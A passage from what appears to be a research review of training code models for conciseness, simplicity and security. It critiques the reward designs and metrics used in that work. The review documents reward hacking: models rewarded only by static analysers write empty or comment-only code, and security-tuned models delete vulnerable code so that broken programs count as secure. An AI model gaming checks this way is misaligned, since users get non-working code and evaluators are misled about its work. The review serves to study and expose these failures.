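| Qwen 7B | 20.8% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 17.0% |

After SFT for complexity, Qwen 7B found simple, working solutions to 22.8% of the problems. Its original pass@5 was 20.8%, so its pass@5 must have risen. The same holds for the other five models, and for five of the six after SFT for smells. (A model can solve more problems within five attempts and still fail more often on a single attempt, which these figures cannot exclude.)

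The conciseness column rules out a fall in the share of problems solved only for Llama 1B and Magicoder. Qwen 7B's 17.0% is below its original 20.8%, but the model may have solved other problems with longer programs. The conciseness rate, which is the share of passing programs that are concise, puts an upper limit on how many. For example, after SFT followed by DPO, DeepSeek 1.3B had a concise solution to 32 problems. With five attempts at each, it wrote at most 160 concise programs that passed. These made up 97.2% of all its passing programs, so at most 4 were longer. Even if each of those 4 solved a different problem, the model solved only 36 problems, compared with 43 before tuning.

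That is a fall, though a difference of seven problems in a single test could be chance. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek 1.3B fell after APO training on smells (from 43 to at most 37), and Qwen 7B fell trivially after SFT and DPO for conciseness (from 104 to at most 101). For most other combinations of model and method that score below the original pass@5, the tables are compatible with either a loss or a gain.

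The comparison with models tuned for correctness is more telling. SFT on the shortest passing programs and SFT on the programs that did best on the tests used similar numbers of examples, 3,349 and 3,868, from the same collection of problems. The limits for the conciseness models follow from their rates as before:

| Model | Problems solved after SFT for correctness | Problems solved after SFT for conciseness |
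|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 31 | at most 23 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 74 | at most 57 |
| Qwen 7B | 135 | at most 108 |

For the other three models, the tables don't show which version solved more problems. But at least half the models solved fewer problems after imitating the shortest programs than after imitating the best-tested ones. In another part of the study, models tuned for conciseness wrote 3,485 passing programs across all models and training methods, while those tuned for low complexity wrote 4,548, apparently from the same number of attempts.

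It is unclear why tuning for brevity hurts correctness more than tuning for simplicity does. The shortest of 27 contest solutions may compress several steps into one expression, and a small model that imitates this style has more chances to make a mistake. The complexity pairs may also have taught the models what kind of program the tests expect. Many APPS problems require a program that reads its input and prints the answer, so a model that writes a correct function but never calls it will fail. Training on almost any set of passing programs would correct this, so the rise in pass@5 after tuning for simplicity does not prove that simpler code is more often correct.

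### Security was never tested

The study reports results on its security benchmark, CyberSec, only for the models tuned for security. It did not test the models tuned for brevity, simplicity or speed on that benchmark. The conciseness and complexity scores would not detect the path traversal flaw in the shorter upload function from the earlier example, so the function would count as a success on both.

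It is hard to guess from the training data whether such tuning removes security checks. Yin and colleagues note that APPS problems rarely involve vulnerabilities, so they had to insert flaws artificially for their security pairs. The shortest and longest solutions to a contest problem will seldom differ in a path check, so the labels rarely penalize one directly. But the data also contains almost no cases where the extra lines are worth having. Running the existing models on the existing benchmark would show whether they also leave out checks when handling files and querying databases.

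The researchers also kept the six sets of pairs separate. No model received both a label favoring the short upload function and one favoring the safe version, so the experiment didn't test what happens when these preferences compete.

### Does the complexity score reward simple code?

The chosen programs in the complexity pairs have a mean cyclomatic complexity of 0.55, which is odd because even a function with no branches should score 1. Yin and colleagues measured complexity with Radon, an open-source tool for Python. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics* defines the score as the number of decisions in a block of code plus 1, and its *Command-line Usage* lists only functions, methods and classes as blocks. A program with none of these should have no blocks to score. Tessl's third-party documentation of Radon gives the average over an empty list as 0, so such programs could bring the mean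 below 1.

Two invented programs show the consequence. Both read the number of values from one line and the values from the next, then print the sum of the even values.

```python
# Program E
input()
total = 0
for x in map(int, input().split()):
    if x % 2 == 0:
        total += x
print(total)

# Program F
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
    for x in nums:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
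    return total

input()
print(sum_even(map(int, input().split())))
```

Both programs have the same two decision points, the loop and the condition. Program F scores 3 for its function. Program E has no function, so it would score 0 however many branches it had. A pair built from these scores would mark E as chosen, and a long, tangled script would be chosen over a tidy set of small functions for the same reason.

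If programs with functions score at least 1 and programs without them score 0, a mean of 0.55 implies that at least 45% of the chosen programs have no functions. The mean fits the documentation well, but this is an inference about how the researchers scored their programs. Low scores could also come from a Radon setting that starts the count at 0 instead of 1.

Scripts without functions would explain some of the results. An untuned model that tends to wrap its solution in a function would score as more complex than a baseline without one. Qwen 7B's simplicity rate could then jump from 30.0% to 96.2% largely because the model stopped writing functions. After APO, its passing programs have an average complexity of 0.63, so by the same reasoning at least 37% of them contain no functions. This hardly matters in a ten-line contest solution, but developers rely on functions to test and reuse code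 in larger programs. A model that had learned to avoid functions would be harder to work with there, even as its complexity score improved.

Yin and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. Ten professional engineers, each with at least five years' experience, compared 355 passing programs from the tuned models with the APPS baselines and judged whether the model's program was less complex. The engineers agreed with the score in 94.6% of cases. Agreement on conciseness, judged on 347 programs, was 96.0%.

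This is evidence that the tuned models' programs also looked simpler to people. It is weaker evidence for the score's validity, because the engineers' ratings and the score-based ratings each classed about nine in ten of the programs as simpler. Random ratings in those proportions would agree 83% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) is about 0.68 for complexity, compared with 0.83 for conciseness.

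The published percentages also show that engineers judged 35 of the 355 programs no simpler than the baseline, but the score counted 11 of those 35 as simpler. These cases matter most for training because a model can exploit them. The sample also contains only working programs by small models. Such models tend to solve the easier problems, where a short script without functions is sensible. The engineers may therefore have seldom had to choose between a long script and a program well divided into functions, which is the comparison the score is most likely to get wrong.

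### Reinforcement learning on analyser scores alone

Yin and colleagues discarded failing programs before building these pairs, so a model could not learn from them to prefer empty files. Reinforcement learning has no such safeguard if the reward comes only from an analyser. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in early experiments with this kind of reward, the model learned to write empty code or only comments. An analyser finds no flaws in an empty program, which also runs without errors and so avoids penalties for crashing.

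They give no figures for those early runs, but a later experiment measures a milder version of the problem. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with PPO on contest problems and used MyPy, a static analyser for Python, to look for missing type annotations, mismatched types and similar defects. A program earned a quality reward of 1 if MyPy found nothing and 0 otherwise. Other models received a reward for the share of tests passed, or a combination of the two:

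| Model and reward | Passes all tests | No defect found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, untuned | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B, quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B, tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B, combined | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B, untuned | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B, quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B, combined | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

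With the quality reward alone, the smallest model's programs were almost perfectly clean, but fewer than one in twenty worked. The 7B model lost only 2.5 points of correctness, and the 3B model, which is not in the table, lost 3.3. A plausible reason is that the larger models could already write working code and only needed to add annotations. Once MyPy reported no errors, the reward gave them no incentive to change anything else. Any model could earn the reward with trivial code, but this may be the easier option for a model that struggles to annotate a real solution correctly.

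Adding the tests removed the problem. For a program that runs, the combined reward is a weighted average:

$$R=a\,r_{\text{quality}}+(1-a)\,r_{\text{tests}}$$

Unlike a gated reward, an equally weighted average gives an empty program half the maximum score, 0.5. A clean program scores 0.75 if it passes half its tests and 1 if it passes all of them. On a problem that the model cannot solve at all, an empty file therefore scores at least as high as any real attempt. This did little visible harm in the experiment, since the models trained on the combined reward passed more tests than the untuned ones at every model size.

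Weaker safeguards, such as those in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), would not have been enough. The paper describes one reward that checks whether the extracted code is empty and another, based on Pylint, that applies only if the code parses. A file containing only a comment passes both checks. Only a test of the program's behaviour can distinguish it from a solution.

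The tests-only models show the opposite side effect, in one of the few cases where researchers measured security after training for something else. On tasks that involve database queries, Yao and colleagues used a detector for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a query. The untuned 7B model wrote code with no detected flaw for 75 of 85 tasks. After training on tests alone, it passed the tests on 74 tasks instead of 55, but only 5 of its 85 programs had no detected flaw. The 0.5B and 3B models fell to 4 and 7 such programs. The detector is deliberately strict, so it may have flagged some harmless code, but it was not used to train these models, so they could not have learned to exploit it.

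A database query built by joining strings returns the same rows as a safe one on ordinary input, so the tests presumably did not favor the safe version. Passing the tests and avoiding security flaws did not conflict in these tasks. With the combined reward, the 7B model passed the tests on 73 tasks, and the detector found no flaw in any of its programs.

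## What does tuning for security cost?

On general coding benchmarks, a model tuned for security usually passes about as many tests as before. On tasks where security matters, it often writes fewer working programs, and some of its programs pass a security check only because the risky part is missing. The papers that introduced the earlier methods could not show this because they measured security and correctness on different sets of tasks.

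### Learning from real fixes: SVEN and SafeCoder

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They trained two prefixes, short sequences of vectors that the model processes before the prompt. One steers the model toward secure code, and the other toward vulnerable code, for testing the model's weak points. The training data came from 803 security fixes, each with the function before and after the change. The researchers checked the fixes by hand because programmers often mix a fix with unrelated edits.

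SVEN treats the tokens that a fix changed differently from the rest. Let $P_{\text{sec}}$, $P_{\text{vul}}$ and $P_0$ be the model's next-token probabilities with the secure prefix, with the vulnerable prefix and with neither. For a secure program, the loss is:

$$\sum_{\text{changed}}\Big[-\log P_{\text{sec}}(y_t)-w_1\log\frac{P_{\text{sec}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{sec}}(y_t)+P_{\text{vul}}(y_t)}\Big]+w_2\sum_{\text{unchanged}}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{sec}}\,\|\,P_0\big)$$

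The first term makes the fix more probable under the secure prefix, and the second widens the gap between the two prefixes. The last term protects the model's general ability by penalizing predictions for the unchanged code that move away from the original model's. With the secure prefix, the share of programs from CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, that were secure rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. He and Vechev report that its HumanEval scores stayed close to the original model's.

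He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, found that SVEN's last term pulls against the others. When they varied its weight on two models, they could have more security or more working code, but not the best of both. Their own method, SafeCoder, mixes security pairs with ordinary instruction data in a single training run. The ordinary examples get the usual SFT loss. For a security pair, the loss covers only the tokens that differ between the secure program $y^+$ and the vulnerable program $y^-$:

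$$-\sum_{\text{differing}}\log P(y^+_t)\;-\sum_{\text{differing}}\log\big(1-P(y^-_t)\big)$$

In one pair, both programs generate an encryption key and differ only in its length, 2,048 bits versus 1,024, so the training signal comes only from that number. When the researchers trained on all tokens instead, the share of secure programs from StarCoder-1B dropped from 92.1% to 79.9%.

The second sum also penalises vulnerable tokens more gently than a loss that lowers their log-probability directly. Its gradient lowers a token's logit in proportion to the token's probability $P$, while the simpler loss lowers it in proportion to $1-P$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, these factors are 0.01 and 0.99. SafeCoder should therefore avoid most of the squeezing effect, which is strongest when training pushes down something that was already improbable.

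He et al. compared six models trained with SafeCoder to versions trained on the same instruction data without it. With SafeCoder, the share of secure programs rose by 21 to 30 percentage points, to about 90%. Pass@1 on HumanEval fell in all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. On MBPP, it changed little in four models, fell by 2.7 points in CodeLlama and rose by 5.6 in Phi-2. The researchers call this "security-for-free", which is slightly generous but nearly accurate by these measures. The benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of flaw in the training data. On other kinds, only one of the four models tested became clearly more secure.

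### Learning from invented scenarios: ProSec

Real fixes for security flaws are scarce. A search of 145 million commits by He and colleagues ended up with 465 usable examples. In *PROSEC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) generated their examples instead. They gave a general-purpose language model an ordinary task and a type of flaw, and had it write a new task in which a programmer could easily introduce that flaw. For example, one ordinary task is to find the first character in a string that does not repeat. The new task asks for a web application that does this and also displays the original string, which makes it easy to introduce cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser.

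The model to be tuned attempts the new task, and a static analyser flags its vulnerable answers. The same model then repairs them with the analyser's findings in the prompt. Each repaired program becomes the chosen response in a preference pair, and the vulnerable original becomes the rejected one.

If the model trains on those pairs alone, and a function that sanitises text appears only in the chosen programs, the model may learn to call it everywhere, even in a command-line program where it would garble the output. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs for the ordinary tasks, in which the ordinary program is chosen and the repaired one rejected, so that the model has to learn which tasks need the sanitiser.

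They trained with SimPO, whose loss compares the average log-probability per token, $s(y)$, of the two programs and asks for a margin $\gamma$ between them:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big)$$

The share of vulnerable programs fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. Training the same models on SafeCoder's data instead left the shares at 44.7% and 40.3%. Average pass@1 on two multilingual coding benchmarks rose slightly for both models.

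The ordinary-task pairs were essential. With only 10% of those available, the model wrote vulnerable code 5.9% of the time, but its pass rate was 15.3%. With 70%, it wrote vulnerable code 25.6% of the time and its pass rate was 45.1%. A ranking by vulnerabilities alone would put the first model far ahead, although its pass rate was only about a third of the second's.

### Confining the preference to the flaw: LPO

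*Localized preference optimization* (LPO), the method proposed in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, combines a preference loss with SafeCoder's idea of training on the differing tokens. SFT comes first and teaches the model to write a short explanation of the likely flaw, followed by the secure program. The second stage uses this loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{LPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[d(y_w)-d(y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big)-\alpha\sum_{\text{shared}}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})$$

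Here $d(y)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of only the differing tokens, divided by the length of the program. The last sum is the SFT term that restored StarCoder2's pass@1. It covers all the other tokens, including the explanation, and has a small weight ($\alpha=0.05$).

All four models in the study wrote far less flawed code after LPO and also passed more coding tests than before any tuning. Much of that second improvement came from the SFT stage, in which the models imitated programs by GPT-4o. A comparison with SFT alone gives a better idea of what the preference stage cost:

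| Model | Flawed programs, SFT | Flawed programs, LPO | HumanEvalX pass@1, SFT | HumanEvalX pass@1, LPO | MBXP pass@1, SFT | MBXP pass@1, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 29.3% | 20.9% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31.1% | 15.6% | 36.5% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 40.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 14.7% | 37.1% | 28.7% | 45.5% | 42.1% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 31.6% | 11.4% | 38.2% | 38.9% | 47.5% | 44.9% |

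After security tuning, every model scored lower on MBXP, a set of simple programming tasks. On HumanEvalX, three models gained less than a point each, while Mistral lost more than eight points.

Even these pass rates may underestimate how much tuning for security reduces correctness. In the security tests, the prompt told the models to explain the flaw before writing the program, while in the coding tests they wrote the code straight away. The models were therefore most cautious in the security tests, which didn't check whether their programs worked.

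### Reinforcement learning with a vulnerability judge: SecCoderX

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, used reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs in their method, SecCoderX. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to detect whether a program contains a given type of flaw. They preferred this to a static analyser because analysers are slow, cover a limited set of flaws and often need code that compiles. They trained the code model on 24,000 synthetic tasks, each designed to invite one known flaw, and used the reward model to check its answers for that flaw.

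These tasks have no tests. To keep the programs useful, the reward compares each one with what the model wrote for the same task before tuning:

$$R=f+v+\ell+v\,\ell\,(1+a)$$

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| $f$, format | 1 if the answer is formatted as code, otherwise 0 |
| $v$, security | 2 if the reward model finds no flaw, otherwise 0 |
| $\ell$, length | 1 if the number of lines is between 30% below and 50% above the earlier program's; −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% below; otherwise −2 |
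| $a$, similarity | 0 to 1, according to how closely the program's structure matches the earlier one |

A correctly formatted program of about the original length gets a reward of 2 if it has the flaw, and 7.6 if it is secure and has a similarity of 0.8. An empty program, which is also secure, gets −3. This reward guards against deleting code better than an equally weighted average of quality and tests does. But if a model secures a 20-line program by deleting the one line that does the risky work, the length and structure hardly change, and the program still gets nearly the full reward.

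In practice, the models do not seem to have made much use of this. On average over two security benchmarks, the share of secure programs rose by 5 to 8 points in the three models tested. The function score for the same tasks rose by 2.4 points in CodeLlama and fell by about 1 point in each of the two Qwen2.5-Coder models. The larger Qwen model's function score was 3.4 points higher when it was trained without the vulnerability reward than with the full reward, so some trade-off remains in SecCoderX too.

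### Two scores from two sets of tasks

These are the developers' own results for CodeLlama-7B. The "before" figures for SafeCoder come from a version with ordinary instruction tuning, and the other "before" figures come from the model as released. Each team used its own benchmarks, so the rows are not comparable.

| Method | Secure programs on security tasks | Pass@1 on general coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
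| SafeCoder | 66.6% → 91.2% | 36.8% → 35.9% |
| ProSec | 48.0% → 74.0% | 24.9% → 29.0% |
| LPO | 44.4% → 84.4% | 30.4% → 37.2% |
| SecCoderX | 64.5% → 73.6% | 26.0% → 28.3% |

The two columns describe different programs, so they cannot show how many programs were both secure and working. If 84% of the programs written for the security tasks are secure, the share that is both secure and working could be anything from 0 to 84%, whatever the model's pass rate on other tasks.

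The security scores for SVEN, SafeCoder and LPO leave out code that an analyser cannot parse or compile. This adds to the problem, because a model can score well even if many of its programs are invalid. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 40 do not parse and 55 of the other 60 are secure. It scores 92%, although at most 55 of the 100 programs are both secure and usable.

### The same tasks before and after

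In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) tested the same programs for both correctness and security. They gave models the same tasks with and without each of four techniques, ran the resulting programs against tests, and counted a program as secure only if none of three static analysers flagged it. One set of 1,140 Python tasks came from BigCodeBench, which includes tests. For a second set of 1,201 security-related tasks, they had a language model write test inputs and took the expected outputs from the reference solutions.

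Of the four techniques, SVEN and SafeCoder involve training, while CodeGuard+ and PromSec leave the model unchanged. CodeGuard+ adds security hints to the prompt and changes how the model chooses tokens. PromSec keeps rewriting the prompt until an analyser finds no problems.

The following table shows what happened to working programs on BigCodeBench after the two kinds of training. It leaves out StarCoder-1B, which wrote too few working programs for its percentages to be meaningful.

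| Model | Technique | Share of insecure, working programs that became secure but broken | Share of secure, working programs that stayed secure but broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | SVEN | 18.8% | 69.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | SafeCoder | 22.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SVEN | 2.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SafeCoder | 1.0% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | SVEN | 47.3% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | SafeCoder | 13.7% | 28.4% |
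| Mistral-7B | SVEN | 8.3% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B | SafeCoder | 13.9% | 84.1% |

The last column is more worrying because the analysers had found nothing wrong with those programs. Working programs were lost with no measurable gain in security, so the damage isn't limited to clumsy repairs of real flaws.

The percentages overstate the net loss because they cover only tasks that the original model had solved. Any change to a model will make it fail some of those tasks and solve others that it had failed. But Dai and colleagues found that most techniques also lowered the overall pass rate. On the security-related tasks, SVEN and SafeCoder each cut CodeLlama's pass rate by more than half.

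The researchers read the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had become secure but broken to find out how this had happened. With SVEN, this was the outcome for 69 of the 146 programs that had worked but been insecure. In 52 of the 69, the model had left out the vulnerable code. Another 6 were junk, such as one word repeated over and over, and 2 still had a flaw that the analysers had missed. The remaining 9 were incomplete in other ways, such as lacking an import. Of the 20 SafeCoder cases, 12 were deletions, 5 were missed flaws, and none were junk.

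The clearest published example comes from CodeGuard+, which does not involve training. The task was to create a set of files with a random number in each. DeepSeek-Coder's original program passed every test, but it created a folder from unchecked outside input, which is a path traversal flaw like the one in the upload example. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the imports and the first line of the function, and this program counts as a security success.

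Prompting for security can evidently harm functionality as much as training does. PromSec lowered GPT-4o's pass rate on BigCodeBench from 60.4% to 46.2%, and with DeepSeek-Coder, 92% of the programs it left secure but broken were cases of deleted code. Neither prompting nor training reliably preserved security either. With Mistral, the training methods SVEN and SafeCoder each introduced a detectable security flaw into 11.8% of the programs that had been secure.

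None of this contradicts SVEN's results on HumanEval. SVEN's last loss term keeps the model's predictions stable on the unchanged parts of its training programs, but nothing in the training checks whether a new program works correctly. SafeCoder's loss on security pairs doesn't check this either.

### Why ProSec looks harmless in one study and harmful in another

Xu and colleagues state that ProSec makes models more secure without reducing their usefulness. Wu and colleagues report that earlier methods, including ProSec, lowered a combined score by 14% to 54%. The score is the effective safety rate (ESR):

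$$\mathrm{ESR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if program $i$ is secure and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ measures how well the program does its task, from 0 to 1. A secure program that passes half its tests adds half a point, and a vulnerable program adds nothing. This metric is a more lenient version of the functional-and-secure rate.

Wu and colleagues' results for CodeLlama-7B show that both claims can hold for the same model. In the table, HumanEval+ measures general coding, and an analyser assesses the security of the code written for CyberSecEval tasks.

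| Version | General coding, pass@1 | General coding, pass@10 | Security tasks: secure | Security tasks: function | Security tasks: ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 26.0% | 57.3% | 64.5% | 36.3% | 21.0% |
| ProSec | 26.0% | 34.8% | 77.0% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| SafeCoder | 34.9% | 68.9% | 79.1% | 25.9% | 18.7% |
| SecCoderX | 28.3% | 59.2% | 73.6% | 38.6% | 25.8% |

ProSec did not change pass@1 on general coding and raised the share of secure programs, much as Xu and colleagues had found. But on the security tasks, the function score fell by more than half. Those function scores are less certain because a language model assigned them, but CWEval, a second benchmark with real unit tests, also shows a fall, from 42.5% to 27.4%.

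The design of ProSec's data may explain this. The pairs that protect usefulness all come from ordinary tasks, which resemble those in general benchmarks. On the security tasks, a repaired program became the chosen one if it parsed, was long enough and passed the analyser's checks, without any test of whether it still worked.

The two models scored equally on pass@1, but the pass@10 column shows a loss for the ProSec version. With ten attempts, the untuned model solved 57.3% of the general problems and the ProSec version solved 34.8%. The ProSec version therefore solved fewer problems, but it solved those more consistently. Xu and colleagues reported only pass@1.

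The range of 14% to 54% also sounds larger than the underlying changes because it gives relative falls in the average ESR over the two security benchmarks. The smallest fall is SafeCoder's on CodeLlama, from 20.0 to 17.2, and the largest is ProSec's on the smaller Qwen model, from 28.4 to 13.1. In percentage points, the falls are between about 3 and 15.

The choice of metric does not explain everything, because the usual benchmark also shows a loss on the larger Qwen model. ProSec lowered that model's pass@1 on general coding from 79.9% to 59.5%, and SafeCoder lowered it to 62.1%. Wu and colleagues had to reproduce ProSec for this model, and they were comparing it with their own method. Jingxuan He and colleagues designed SafeCoder for a model's first instruction tuning and say that it does not cover models that are already instruction-tuned, as the Qwen models were, so some of SafeCoder's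 loss may come from using it outside its intended setting.

Whether security tuning raises or lowers measured security depends on the benchmark. On CyberSecEval, ProSec and SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs in all three models. On CWEval, which runs the programs to judge their security, both methods lowered that share in all three. This is probably because a broken program cannot pass a security test that runs it, but an analyser may still find no flaws in it.

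### When the secure examples are overbuilt

Security fixes usually add code, so a preference for secure programs is partly a preference for longer ones. In the data for LPO, the secure programs average 20.4 lines and the insecure ones 17.8. Some of the extra code has little to do with fixing the flaw. In one pair, the task is to download a web page, and the insecure program skips the certificate check and selects an outdated encryption protocol. The secure program corrects both, but it also adds an exception handler that prints an error message and returns nothing. LPO's loss therefore rewards the handler along with the fix, which may be why the tuned models write surplus try-except blocks.

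Repeated revision makes it worse. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* includes a function that asks the operating system what type a file is. Simplified and with new names, the central lines after one and three rounds of revision are:

```python
# After one round
os.popen(f"file {name}").read()

# After three rounds
quoted = shlex.quote(name)
subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/file", quoted])
```

The version after one round lets an attacker add commands to the file name, so further revision was justified. The version after three rounds prevents this in two ways. It puts quotation marks around unusual names, then passes the name directly to the program without a command line. These protections conflict because, without a command line, nothing removes the quotation marks, so the program can no longer find a file called `my report.pdf`. The researchers present the example as unnatural code with too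 many layers of protection. It also shows that such code can fail on inputs that a simple test would not include.

They dealt with the problem by stopping after one round, which kept the programs simpler but left more flaws in the data. The SFT term and the written explanation of the flaw also held back overengineering. When they removed either one, they found similar overbuilt code among the model's errors. Without the explanation, StarCoder2's pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 18.8%, while its code stayed about as secure. They did not report whether the tuned models' programs became longer overall.

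SecCoderX limits bloat more directly, by penalising any program more than 50% longer than the original. Adding a security check is therefore more likely to trigger the penalty in a short program than in a long one. Suppose the untuned model solves the upload task with Program A, which takes four lines including the setup. Program B adds the path check and takes eight lines, so it is 100% longer and its length score is −2. Its total reward is at most −3, while the vulnerable Program A gets 2. Adding the same four-line check to a 40-line program would not be penalised.

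## Can a model be trained on several code preferences at once without these losses?

Many of these losses were in properties that the training signal did not score, so the obvious remedy is to score them too. Several experiments have improved two or three properties at once this way. Success depends on how researchers combine the scores and on whether each score is accurate enough to train on. The evidence is also narrow, because in the comparison tables of Kadam's review, no study of security reports readability or run time, and no study of efficiency reports security or readability.

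### Adding, multiplying and gating scores

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a small code model with the simplest combination, a weighted sum:

$$R=0.6\,F+0.4\,S$$

Here $F$ measures correctness, and $S$ comes from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. $S$ is 1 when the scan finds nothing and falls toward 0 as the findings get worse. If $F$ is the share of tests passed, a program that fails every test but scans clean, such as an empty file, scores 0.40. A program with the worst possible scan scores 0.36 if it passes 60% of its tests, and must pass more than two thirds of them to score higher than the empty file.

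Two other combinations avoid this. A product, $F\times S$, is zero if either score is zero. A gated reward is zero unless the program passes every test, in which case it can be $0.6+0.4\,S$.

| Program | Weighted sum | Product | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every test, clean scan | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 60% of tests, worst scan | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 60% of tests, clean scan | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0 |
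| Passes every test, worst scan | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Passes every test, clean scan | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reward that multiplies correctness and security scores treats a working but vulnerable program like an empty one, so a model that can solve a task only insecurely gets no credit. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem with speed, where a correct but slow program can score as low as a wrong one under its product reward. Some variants of that reward compress the speed score into the range from ½ to 1, which should keep correct but slow programs above wrong ones.

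The gate scores working programs above broken ones but gives no partial credit. If a model rarely passes every test, nearly all its programs get zero reward, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. A gate therefore suits a model that already solves many of its training tasks. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using preference rewards only for secondary goals and, where possible, giving them only to programs that run correctly.

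One compromise is to give rewards in stages, each depending on the one before. *CorrGRPO* (2026) combines seven rewards, several of which work this way, since a program has to parse before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass the tests. A weak model can earn partial credit at each stage, but full credit still requires passing every test. On a set of LeetCode problems, the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest pass@1 (24.12%), but the 0.5B model had the largest share of programs faster than the reference solution (67.86%). The speed measure covers only eligible programs, so the smallest model may look fast because it solves only easy problems.

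Combined rewards can work as intended. Kadam cites a result from *RLPF*, which adds speed bonuses to a correctness reward. After training for correctness alone, 36.6% of the model's correct programs were slow, compared with 15.0% after training with the bonuses.

But adding scores together can hide a loss. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) trained models on four signals at once: passing tests, staying within the time limit, avoiding bugs and keeping to a suitable length. Ordinary GRPO achieved a competitive pass@1 by concentrating on the dominant rewards, but its programs became too alike, and it did worse when allowed up to 20 attempts (pass@20). ProSec's fall in pass@10 was a similar loss. The paper's method, which balances the objectives, reached a pass@20 of 57.17% with a 3B Qwen model.

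### A security score that never varied

On strict contest problems, the share of tests a small model passes is nearly always zero. Sijwali and Saha found that about 60% of failures were wrong output and another 25% were programs that printed nothing. They therefore gave partial credit for correctness: 0.2 if the program parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints anything, and up to 1 as it passes more tests.

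This makes learning easier but widens the loophole in the weighted sum. A program that prints one irrelevant word and has a clean scan now scores $0.6\times0.6+0.4=0.76$, which is more than the 0.60 still given to a program that passes every test but has the worst scan result.

The loophole did not matter in the pilot, because the scanner flagged none of the programs. Sijwali and Saha tested four versions of the model on 20 problems each. The average reward was 0.40 for three versions and 0.41 for the fourth, and 0.40 of that came from the security score. If the programs written during training were as clean as those in the test, they all received the same security score, so the score could not teach the model to prefer one program over another.

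The clean scans are also weak evidence of security. More than half of the programs from the supervised fine-tuned version did not parse, yet all of them counted as clean. Sijwali and Saha's benchmark of larger models had the same problem. Only 20.2% of StarCoder2-7B's programs were valid Python, yet 99.7% counted as clean. DeepSeek-6.7B had a lower security score, 96.3%, although 83.4% of its programs were valid Python.

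After continued reinforcement learning with partial credit, 60% of programs parsed, compared with 45% after SFT, and one program out of 20 passed at least one test. Sijwali and Saha call this a pilot and ask for a larger study with ablations. It shows that the training pipeline runs, but it does not test whether a weighted sum protects security. Testing that would require tasks on which the model sometimes writes vulnerable code.

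Merging two properties into one score creates a different problem, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses a single linter score for style and vulnerabilities. Depending on how such a score weights its findings, a model could offset the penalty for an injection flaw by tidying its imports.

### FALCON: attacking the program instead of reading it

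No method of combining scores helps if one of them is wrong. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) present FALCON, a system that bases its security score on actual attacks. They compare this score with scores from tools that only read the code.

1. A language model, the attacker, writes probes: short scripts that call the program with hostile input. For the upload function, a probe could plant a file with a unique marker outside the upload folder, then request it by a path such as `../secret.txt`. The attacker does not predict the result or judge whether the program is secure.
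2. Automatic checks discard misleading probes, such as one that replaces the function under test or opens the planted file itself. The other probes run in a sandbox, which records return values, errors and side effects.
3. A verifier inspects this record. During training, it uses only fixed rules, which look for crashes and for 21 kinds of suspicious behaviour. If the marker appears in what Program A returns, the attack has succeeded.

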